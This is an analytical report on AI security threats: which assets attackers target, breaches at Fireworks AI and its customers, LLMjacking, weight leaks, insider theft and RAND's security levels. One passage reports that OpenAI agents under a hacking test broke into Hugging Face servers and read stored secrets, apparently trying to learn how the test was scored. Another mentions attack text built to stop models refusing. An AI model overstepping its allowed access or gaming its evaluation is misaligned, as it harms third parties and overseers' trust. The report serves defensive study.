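Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was as good at breaking into computers as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. A criminal who wants a hacking assistant without safeguards can therefore download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and accept being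 about half a year behind. Only a criminal who badly needed the more recent capabilities would have a reason to steal a model from a frontier developer.

Open-weight models may be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and concluded that the gap was almost twice as large as the public tests showed. If so, a four-month lag on public tests is closer to eight months. Some of the difference may have come from hosting companies running the open-weight models badly.

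Results for K3.1 Pro also vary widely between tests. A Chinese news report, Wen Zhou's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), gives its score on a test of command-line work as 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, K3.1 Pro came 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

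Gekker and colleagues warn that an adversary who stole a model's weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate looks too high for a released model. The thief gains a lead of perhaps three to eight months over models it could have downloaded, and spends part of that time getting the stolen model to work. The warning is more plausible for unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so downloadable models may be further behind a developer's best work than the published lag, and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

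Free models do much less to deter the theft of a specialised model. A fraudster can't use a public language model to find out which payments a particular bank will block, and a public model can't replace the investors' judgement in Bridgewater's model.

### Knowledge of how to train a model

A competitor may gain more from learning how a developer trains its models than from stealing one of them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and defines it as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It includes ways to design and train a model, cheap methods of improving it after the main training, and techniques for running it faster. The definition excludes general knowledge that is already public, model weights and raw data.

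A stolen weight file gives the thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen insight about how to train models doesn't provide a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example of such an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A company that had learned this method before its publication could have made each of its later models much more useful.

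The value of an insight depends on how much the thief spends on training. If the insight makes training g times as efficient, then

> saving = training budget × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

Better methods have been tripling training efficiency about once a year. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on training would save about $667 million if it stole a year's progress. Stealing a single technique is more realistic, and one that improved efficiency by 20% would save the developer $167 million. The same technique would save a start-up with a $3 million budget only $500,000, and it would save a criminal gang nothing. In practice, the large developer would probably spend the same amount and train a better model.

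Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though someone who lacks them might sell it to someone who has them. They cite DeepSeek, which had fewer chips than its American rivals, as an example of how much good methods can help, and credit its success at least partly to new methods, including distillation.

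Insights also seem to keep their value longer than individual models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses about 39% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a particular model. That capability includes the developer's data and staff as well as its methods, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, while some may stay valuable for years.

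Insights are also harder to protect than weights, because researchers need to know them to do their jobs. Even a very valuable idea can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to explain in a phone call.

This argument is based more on judgement than on measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated attacks that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The report does not estimate how much the theft of a particular insight would cost its owner. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, and the stricter versions restrict researchers' travel and communication. A developer that applied those versions might lose more from slower research than it would have lost from theft.

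### Which asset each attacker should want

The table gives a likely order of preference for six kinds of attacker, judged from the evidence above. Individual cases will differ.

| Attacker | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival frontier developer | Insights | Data | Weights |
| A smaller company in the same trade | Data | Weights | Insights |
| An extortionist | Data | Weights | Insights |
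| A fraudster | Weights | Data | Insights |
| A state with frontier developers of its own | Insights | Weights | Data |
| A state without them | Weights | Data | Insights |

A rival developer already has a model nearly as good as the one it might steal. It can also distil the target model through the API, which according to the NSA, CISA and FBI shortens development and cuts the cost of training. Stealing know-how is safer than stealing weights because some techniques leave no visible sign in the finished model. Suppose the rival in the first example steals the technique worth $167 million, with a 2% chance of getting caught instead of 50%. Its expected gain is $50 million and its expected cost is $25 million, so the theft is profitable even with a penalty of $1 billion.

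Warden's case for ranking data above the model mostly holds for a smaller company, such as another insurer, because the company can fine-tune a free model for a few dollars once it has the labelled claims. An extortionist also wants data first, because patients' records are damaging as soon as someone can read them. A gang could threaten to publish a frontier model's weights unless it was paid, and would need no chips to do so, but the threat would weaken each month as free models improved.

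A fraudster who wants to get past one bank's model has the clearest reason to steal the model's weights first. The next best target would be the bank's labelled payments, which the fraudster could use to train an imitation.

A state with strong developers of its own is in much the same position as a rival company, but has less to fear from the courts. It should prefer insights unless the target has an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, in which case the weights might be worth more than any single technique. A state without such developers can't do much with a training recipe, but it can run a stolen model on a few racks of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro would give it most of the same abilities for free, so the stolen weights add value mainly in work where a few months' lead matters, such as breaking into networks before their owners fix the flaws.

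## What attackers have taken so far

Actual incidents can test some of those predicted rankings. Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. The intruders reached access keys, customer datasets and model weights, so the case gives a rough idea of what thieves do when several of these assets are within reach.

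### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks noticed the first intrusion on 6 October. Someone was using the company's own internal credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder found keys and tokens that customers had stored in the settings of model-evaluation jobs, and that these gave access to other systems. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or queries.

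Fireworks AI had to revise its earlier statement on 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

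Fireworks has not said whose incomplete models these were or how close to finished they were. Since the company specialises in open-weight models, many were probably customers' fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. If so, the datasets may have been more valuable to the attackers than the models, as in the insurer example.

The second intrusion came through a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked that company on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program on them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruder reached internal data, invoices, payment history and datasets, among other things. According to Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said there were tens of thousands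 of files, some containing customers' data.

Fireworks blamed the October breach of its credentials on a well-known criminal group that was after money. It linked the attacks to LLMjacking, in which criminals use or resell access to someone else's language model. If that was the motive, the intruders mainly wanted keys and found the datasets and unfinished models incidentally. But Fireworks has published little evidence about the motive, and it did not name a culprit for the second intrusion.

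Fireworks AI found no evidence that live queries or answers had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese report on the November bulletin. The company does not store payment-card numbers, so the intruders could not take those. During the clean-up, Fireworks temporarily stopped running queries in batches and letting customers upload and download datasets themselves.

### The effects on Uber, Cursor and Notion

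Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. David notes that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks to use. On 7 October, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read driving licences there, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the breach affected 149,346 people. The credentials were valid, and Uber's alerts never went off. Uber learned of the problem from its supplier on 9 October and then cut the connection. It had found no misuse of the data by mid-November, according to *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026). The thief did not need to extract records from a model, because the licences could be read directly from the storage.

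Cursor makes a code editor in which language models do much of the programming. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of these models at work, which it was allowed to use for training. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company describes how the intruder got from those records to its customers:

1. The intruder obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records, mostly from 2025. They came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on the editor's privacy setting.
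2. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used these to get into software services that Cursor's staff use, and read archived source code, customer-support messages and contact details.
3. One stolen credential opened the system that delivers add-ons to Cursor's users. On 29 October the intruder replaced an add-on for Anthropic's assistant Claude Code with a malicious copy. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 people.

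Cursor says the intruder never reached its production systems, live queries or customers' code repositories. Cursor last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November and blocked that attempt. The intruder's most dangerous step was getting a tampered program onto other people's computers, which it did without copying or altering a model.

Notion, which makes software for shared documents, learned only gradually how much data it had lost. On 2 November Fireworks told it that intruders had reached a small dataset, which turned out to contain artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and a day later deleted everything it held at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset. That dataset included customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant, which Notion had sent to Fireworks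 for classification. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), it affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, and most of the conversations had no label showing who wrote them.

None of the three companies reported losing weights, but Cursor's and Notion's data was exposed because of work on models. Cursor had shared its records for training, and Notion wanted a model to sort its conversations. A company that hires outside help with its models often has to hand over data and keys, which a thief can use directly.

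### LLMjacking

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, dates LLMjacking to May 2024. In this attack, someone finds or steals a key to a company's account with a model provider, or finds a model server that the company has left open to the internet. The attacker then sends queries, and the company pays for them.

*The Rise of LLMJacking*, published in November 2026 by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, describes the trade. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients, had dealt with several cases that year at banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone shut the intruders out.

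Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that one group of criminals breaks into companies and collects keys, while another pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions to it. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think Jet Night can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

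One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The calls cost about $2 each, so they seem more likely to have been for long programming tasks than short chats. Jet Night charges $60 a month and would have to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the same sum. The victim therefore probably lost far more than the thieves gained, and an owner who estimated the risk from the resale price of stolen access would set aside too little money.

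Some criminals use the access themselves. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack program sent it instructions for the model to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, so the number measures interest rather than successful attacks.

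### Why take access instead of weights?

When criminals use a model through a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing. Running the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples takes 13 rented chips, which together cost $26 an hour, or about $19,000 a month. A reseller who had stolen its weights would need more than 300 subscribers at Jet Night's price to pay for one set of chips.

A key is also a short line of text that works immediately, so the thief doesn't have to copy a terabyte of data or set up software to run the model. If the provider releases a better model next month, the key may well work for that too, while a stolen weight file becomes outdated. Symantec adds that criminals who use a stranger's account stay anonymous and avoid having their own accounts banned.

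An attacker with a stolen key loses access as soon as the victim notices and cancels it, which probably explains several outages that Jet Night has announced. The provider's safeguards still apply, which is presumably why the program that Symantec caught wrapped its requests in text designed to stop a model from refusing. The provider can also read the queries, which would deter an intelligence service, so the popularity of LLMjacking among criminals is weak evidence of what states want.

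### Weights that got out

At least three sets of trained weights have leaked. In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its software and image models soon circulated on file-sharing networks, and hobbyists could run them at home without a subscription. NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, so the leak gave away the company's improvements but not the expensive early training.

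The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models. Nobody had to break into Meta, because many people outside the company already had legitimate copies. The leaker has never been publicly identified. There was no sign of a ransom demand or a sale, so the most likely motive was to make the models freely available.

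*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that training the largest of its four models took about a million GPU-hours, or about $2 million at $2 an hour. Meta asked websites to remove the leaked copies, but volunteers had the smaller models running on ordinary laptops within days. Two US senators wrote to Meta to complain that it had done too little to prevent misuse. In July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, with no sign in its plans that the leak had cost it much money.

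The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had posted a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Like Meta, Mistral had let the weights leave its own machines, so no security on those machines could have stopped the leak.

### Insiders and internal secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential documents between 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied text from Google's files into notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing at the time.

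The files described the machinery for training and running large models: Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a network card that connects them. No model's weights were among the trade secrets in the case. While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China and acted as its chief executive. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure as good as anyone's. His lawyer argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but the argument illustrates how widely a large developer has to share its know-how.

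Someone planning a rival company could do more with these designs than with one of Google's models, but only if they had enough money to build chips and data centres on Google's scale.

OpenAI lost similar information in early 2023. In the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, Metz (2024) reported that an intruder got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details about the technology's design. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

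Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives use. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The motive is unclear, and no court has yet ruled on the accusation. A recorder in a meeting room would be more useful for learning what a company plans to build than for stealing a model.

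### Intrusions that stopped short of the weights

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos, a model that it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to it the same day and then used it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person. Using the model does not require a copy of its weights. The access still defeated the purpose of the limited release, because the model's answers are all someone needs to get its help with a cyberattack.

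In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. The eSecurity Planet article *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, published that month, gives both companies' accounts. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude were exposed. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

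Cathedral sells security, so a break-in at a famous company is good advertising for it, while Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion sound small. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic keeps its model weights separate from business systems such as payroll, as it should. An intruder could then do real harm to employees and customers without gaining access to a model.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the site's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

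Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that attackers had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Tampering with those models was a greater danger than theft because most are free to download, and many people would have run the altered versions.

### What was in the haul

The table shows what intruders or insiders obtained in these cases. "No" means the owner or a reporter said the asset was untouched. A dash means only that no loss is publicly known.

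| Incident | Weights | Data | Credentials | Running access | Designs or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No | No | – | – | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, 2024 | Yes, compressed | – | – | – | – |
| LLMjacking, since 2024 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mythos, April 2026 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
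| Hugging Face, July 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fireworks and its customers, October 2026 | Incomplete | Yes | Yes | Suspected motive | Archived code |
| OpenAI engineer, October 2026 | No | – | – | – | Unproven |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026 | No | Yes | – | – | No |

The distillation campaigns are left out because they mainly collected models' answers, though the distillers also used fraudulent accounts to run the models.

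On this evidence, attackers mostly take things other than weights. Criminals who wanted money went for keys, computing power and personal data. Finished weights got out in three of the eleven rows, and two of those leaks began with people outside the developer who already had copies. NovelAI is the only case in which intruders broke in and stole a finished model, and that model was adapted from a free one. No outsider in these incidents broke into a leading developer and copied its best language model.

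Ding's choice fits the prediction that a rival would want know-how first. The table does not test the prediction that a fraudster would start with a bank's model. In the known evasion cases, the criminals succeeded without stealing a model.

Counting rows can mislead us about what attackers want, though, because there are far more keys to steal than frontier models. Even if every attacker preferred weights, most successful thefts would probably be of keys. The table also includes only cases that involved AI companies or models. Model theft would look much rarer still in a list that included every data breach at a bank or hospital.

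A count of incidents also doesn't measure their severity. The theft of one unreleased model that is very good at breaking into networks could matter more than all the LLMjacking bills so far.

### Thefts that never become public

All three complete sets of weights came to light because someone shared them. A spy agency or a fraudster would keep a stolen model private, and the owner would still have the original. Ding began uploading documents in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until December 2023. LLMjacking is much harder to overlook because the victim gets a bill, so it probably makes up a larger share of known incidents than of all incidents.

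A simple calculation shows how little the lack of known secret thefts proves. If each theft has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance that n thefts all stay hidden is

> (1 − d)ⁿ

If each model theft had a 20% chance of being discovered, five thefts would all stay hidden about a third of the time, and ten about 11% of the time. If the chance were 80%, even two thefts would both stay hidden only 4% of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance for frontier developers, and it is likely to be lowest for the most capable thieves.

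A company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. OpenAI's executives told employees about the forum intrusion in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that no customer information had been stolen. The New York Times reported it 15 months later. American states require companies to notify people when certain personal details leak, which is why Uber had to file notices about its drivers' licences. A stolen weight file often contains nothing that those laws cover. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors, but the company makes the first judgement about whether an attack matters to them.

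Early statements also tend to be too reassuring, even when they are honest. Fireworks had to correct its own after a month. The same caution should apply to OpenAI's statement about its engineer and Anthropic's about Cathedral, since both came within weeks of the events.

Good security may also partly explain why so few weight thefts are known. If frontier developers protect their weights better than their payroll data, intruders will more often steal payroll data. A developer that responded by shifting protection from its weights to its payroll data might soon find intruders stealing the weights instead.

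## Turning the value of a model into a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what an organization needs to protect, from whom, against which attacks and at what cost. It is based on the organization's own situation rather than on other organizations' losses. A small hospital's threat model can fit in a spreadsheet, while a frontier developer needs a team to keep its own up to date.

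### The procedure

1. List the assets.
2. Estimate what the owner would lose if an attacker disclosed each one, altered it or made it unavailable.
3. Name the attackers who might want each asset, and estimate what they would gain.
4. Trace the routes by which those attackers could reach it.
5. Choose defences in proportion to the losses they prevent.

The list of assets should include weights, datasets, training code, credentials and serving machines. It should also include checkpoints, which are easy to forget. Training software saves these copies of the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from the last days of a three-month run may be nearly as good as the finished model, and an engineer may have left it on a test server. Know-how belongs on the list too, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that nobody can isolate it as a single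 file.

Each asset needs three estimates of loss because they can differ greatly. Publishing an open-weight model's weights causes its user no loss, but altering them could be disastrous. Losses to customers and strangers should be listed separately, since the owner may never have to pay for them.

The defender can use the decision rule for when an attack is worthwhile to judge roughly whether each attacker is likely to try, then work backwards from the asset to find the routes an attacker could take. Suppose the insurer keeps its model's weights in a cloud storage folder that two engineers, a training program and a backup service can read. The engineers log in from laptops, the training program downloads outside software, and another company runs the backup service. The defender follows each path until it gets to something an outsider can reach, such as an engineer's email. A control that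 blocks several routes, such as a physical key for every login, is usually a good place to start.

Some attack routes exist only for certain products. Mohammadi and colleagues describe side-channel attacks, which infer a model's contents from physical traces such as timing, power use or radio emissions. In one attack, researchers recovered weights from an Nvidia chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. An outsider can hardly take such measurements in a bank's locked data centre, but might take them from a scanner that anyone can buy and that runs a diagnostic model inside.

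### Why one number is not enough

For the last step, the defender needs to compare the cost of each defence with the loss it prevents:

> expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × owner's loss

Risk is usually calculated as likelihood multiplied by damage. The owner's loss determines the damage, while the attacker's gain affects the likelihood by changing how many attempts attackers make. Using a single "value" for both can misdirect the security budget.

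The hospital's readmission model would cost the hospital $2 million if it leaked diagnoses, but it is worth $200 to a thief. The theft of a cloud key would cost the hospital $100,000 and earn the thief $50,000. For illustration, we can assume that attackers make one attempt a year for every $10,000 they could gain, and that one attempt in ten succeeds.

| How the hospital calculates expected annual loss | Model | Cloud key |
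|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss for impact, attacker's gain for likelihood | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Owner's loss for both | $40 million | $100,000 |
| Attacker's gain for both | $0.40 | $25,000 |

The key is more than 12 times as urgent as the model, but if the hospital uses its own loss in both places, the model looks 400 times as urgent as the key. If it uses the thief's gain in both places, it ignores the model, although a few cheap precautions would be worthwhile. Using the model's $5,000 replacement cost in both places gives $250 a year, which is also wrong.

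The two numbers are not always independent, because an extortionist who threatens to publish the diagnoses can demand a share of what the hospital stands to lose. If a gang expected a ransom of $20,000, the expected loss from the model would rise to $400,000 a year, eight times the figure for the key. The procedure therefore names attackers individually instead of assigning each asset a market price.

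### Frameworks for finding assets and attacks

Several published frameworks help with the lists. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, identify eight types of AI asset. The examples here show what each would be in a bank's fraud detector:

| Asset type | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The details of a payment |
| Outputs | The decision to allow or block it |
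| Output details | The fraud score and the reasons for it |
| Dataset | Past payments, labelled honest or fraudulent |
| Model parameters | The weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The accuracy a new version must reach before release |
| Validation or monitoring results | A report that the model often misses small payments to new accounts |
| Hyperparameters | The model's design and training settings |

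Few defenders would think to guard the accuracy report, yet it tells a fraudster exactly where to attack.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also divide confidentiality and integrity into four attacker capabilities each. For confidentiality, an attacker may be able to read an entire asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe when someone uses it. For integrity, an attacker may be able to change anything, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly, or add material without seeing the rest. Denying access is the ninth capability. Someone who controls one of a dataset's two sources can add records without reading the other source, and that may be enough to poison the model. A distiller can write any query and read every answer, but can only infer information about the weights.

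Under this method, a defender examines a product once and records which capabilities each weakness gives an attacker over which assets. When researchers publish a new attack, the defender checks whether anyone could already obtain the capabilities it needs. The eight asset types leave out credentials and serving machines, which the paper treats as conventional infrastructure, so a defender has to add them. The paper calls the dataset "the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI/ML system". It gives no figures to support this, and the claim overgeneralises as much as the same claim about weights would.

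MITRE's ATLAS, the source of several of the cases described earlier, groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as learning about the target, getting access to its model, preparing an attack and causing harm. For example, laying out the stages of the attack on Proofpoint's email filter shows where a defender could have interrupted it. The easiest way would have been to remove the scores from the emails. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the defender has to repeat this analysis for every attack and often can't see inside suppliers' systems. ATLAS provides useful evidence that a technique has worked somewhere, but it doesn't show how often attackers try it.

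NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mainly supplies a common vocabulary. It separates models that predict from models that generate text or images, then classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, it adds misuse to the goals of breaching privacy, integrity and availability. A defender who uses these categories has to say whether an attacker can change training labels, read source code or only send queries. One drawback is that it classes both model extraction and membership inference as privacy attacks, although extraction mostly harms the model's owner and membership inference harms the people whose data was used for training.

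### RAND's attack routes

RAND's 2024 report is much narrower, since it covers only the theft of frontier models' weights, but it goes into more detail. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the owner has not updated |
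| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a hidden weakness in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Model extraction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Measuring emissions from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the building |
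| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with a supplier's software |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the 38 routes on RAND's list are specific to AI. The rest would work against any valuable file, so developers usually need ordinary security first. RAND included a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them testified to secret cases. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

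The experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, assuming an average technology company as the target. They judged eight routes feasible for states but out of reach for criminals and amateurs. They largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about states, side channels and physical break-ins.

The scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each operation has a 5% chance, a state that tries ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success. RAND also warns against judging a state's costs by the market price of its tools. A state that has already bought a $500,000 browser flaw can reuse it for very little, so the cost of trying in the attacker's decision rule may be lower than the market price suggests.

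### Five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker. The budget given for each class is the most that a single operation in that class would typically spend.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
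| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Restricted ways to use the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, encryption during use, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
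| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND advises organisations to finish one before spending heavily on the next. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, even excellent encryption does not protect a model if an engineer with legitimate access takes a bribe.

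Independent layers of defense can stop far more attacks than a single layer. If each stops 90% of attacks, two let through 1% and four let through 0.01%. But if one administrator's password opens all four, they are no better than a single layer against someone who has that password.

RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard. Experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. Beyond that, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The levels also leave out poisoning and most prompt injection, so a bank that reached SL4 could still have a fraud detector that criminals easily fool.

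### How secure are the leading developers?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not verify the story.

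Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't see most of the controls that distinguish SL3 from SL2. But Anthropic's risk report from August supports much of the criticism. According to Faisal, the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also called sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. RAND's SL3 includes insiders and SL4 includes states, so Anthropic's description is consistent with a rating of SL3 or slightly lower. This description is better evidence than the anonymous sources because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

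Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match RAND's, so companies' plans are harder to compare. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of several developers' policies, equates ASL-4 with SL5. It found that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, and required that level only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. According to the review, Anthropic was the only company that planned to protect its weights from states, and it was not on track to do so. Anthropic has since revised its policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that the company now recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

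Nearly all leading developers at least promise to guard their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such commitments in 11 companies' published policies. Some developers are also hiring people with intelligence experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. These commitments and hires don't show that a determined state would fail to steal the weights.

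### The procedure applied to three models

The table applies the procedure to a bank's fraud detector, a hospital's diagnostic model and a frontier language model. Each cell shows the chance of a successful attack in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause. The chances and most of the losses are invented; the other losses come from earlier examples.

| | Bank's fraud detector | Hospital's diagnostic model | Frontier language model |
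|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | 2% × $600,000 = $12,000 | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 | 3% × $2.05 billion = $61.5 million |
| Someone takes the training data | 3% × $2 million = $60,000 | 5% × $5 million = $250,000 | 3% × $20 million = $600,000 |
| Someone manipulates its answers | 50% × $3.6 million = $1.8 million | 0.5% × $3 million = $15,000 | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million |
| It is unavailable for a day | 20% × $107,000 = $21,000 | 20% × $50,000 = $10,000 | 50% × $10 million = $5 million |
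| Main attacker | Fraudsters | Extortionists | States |
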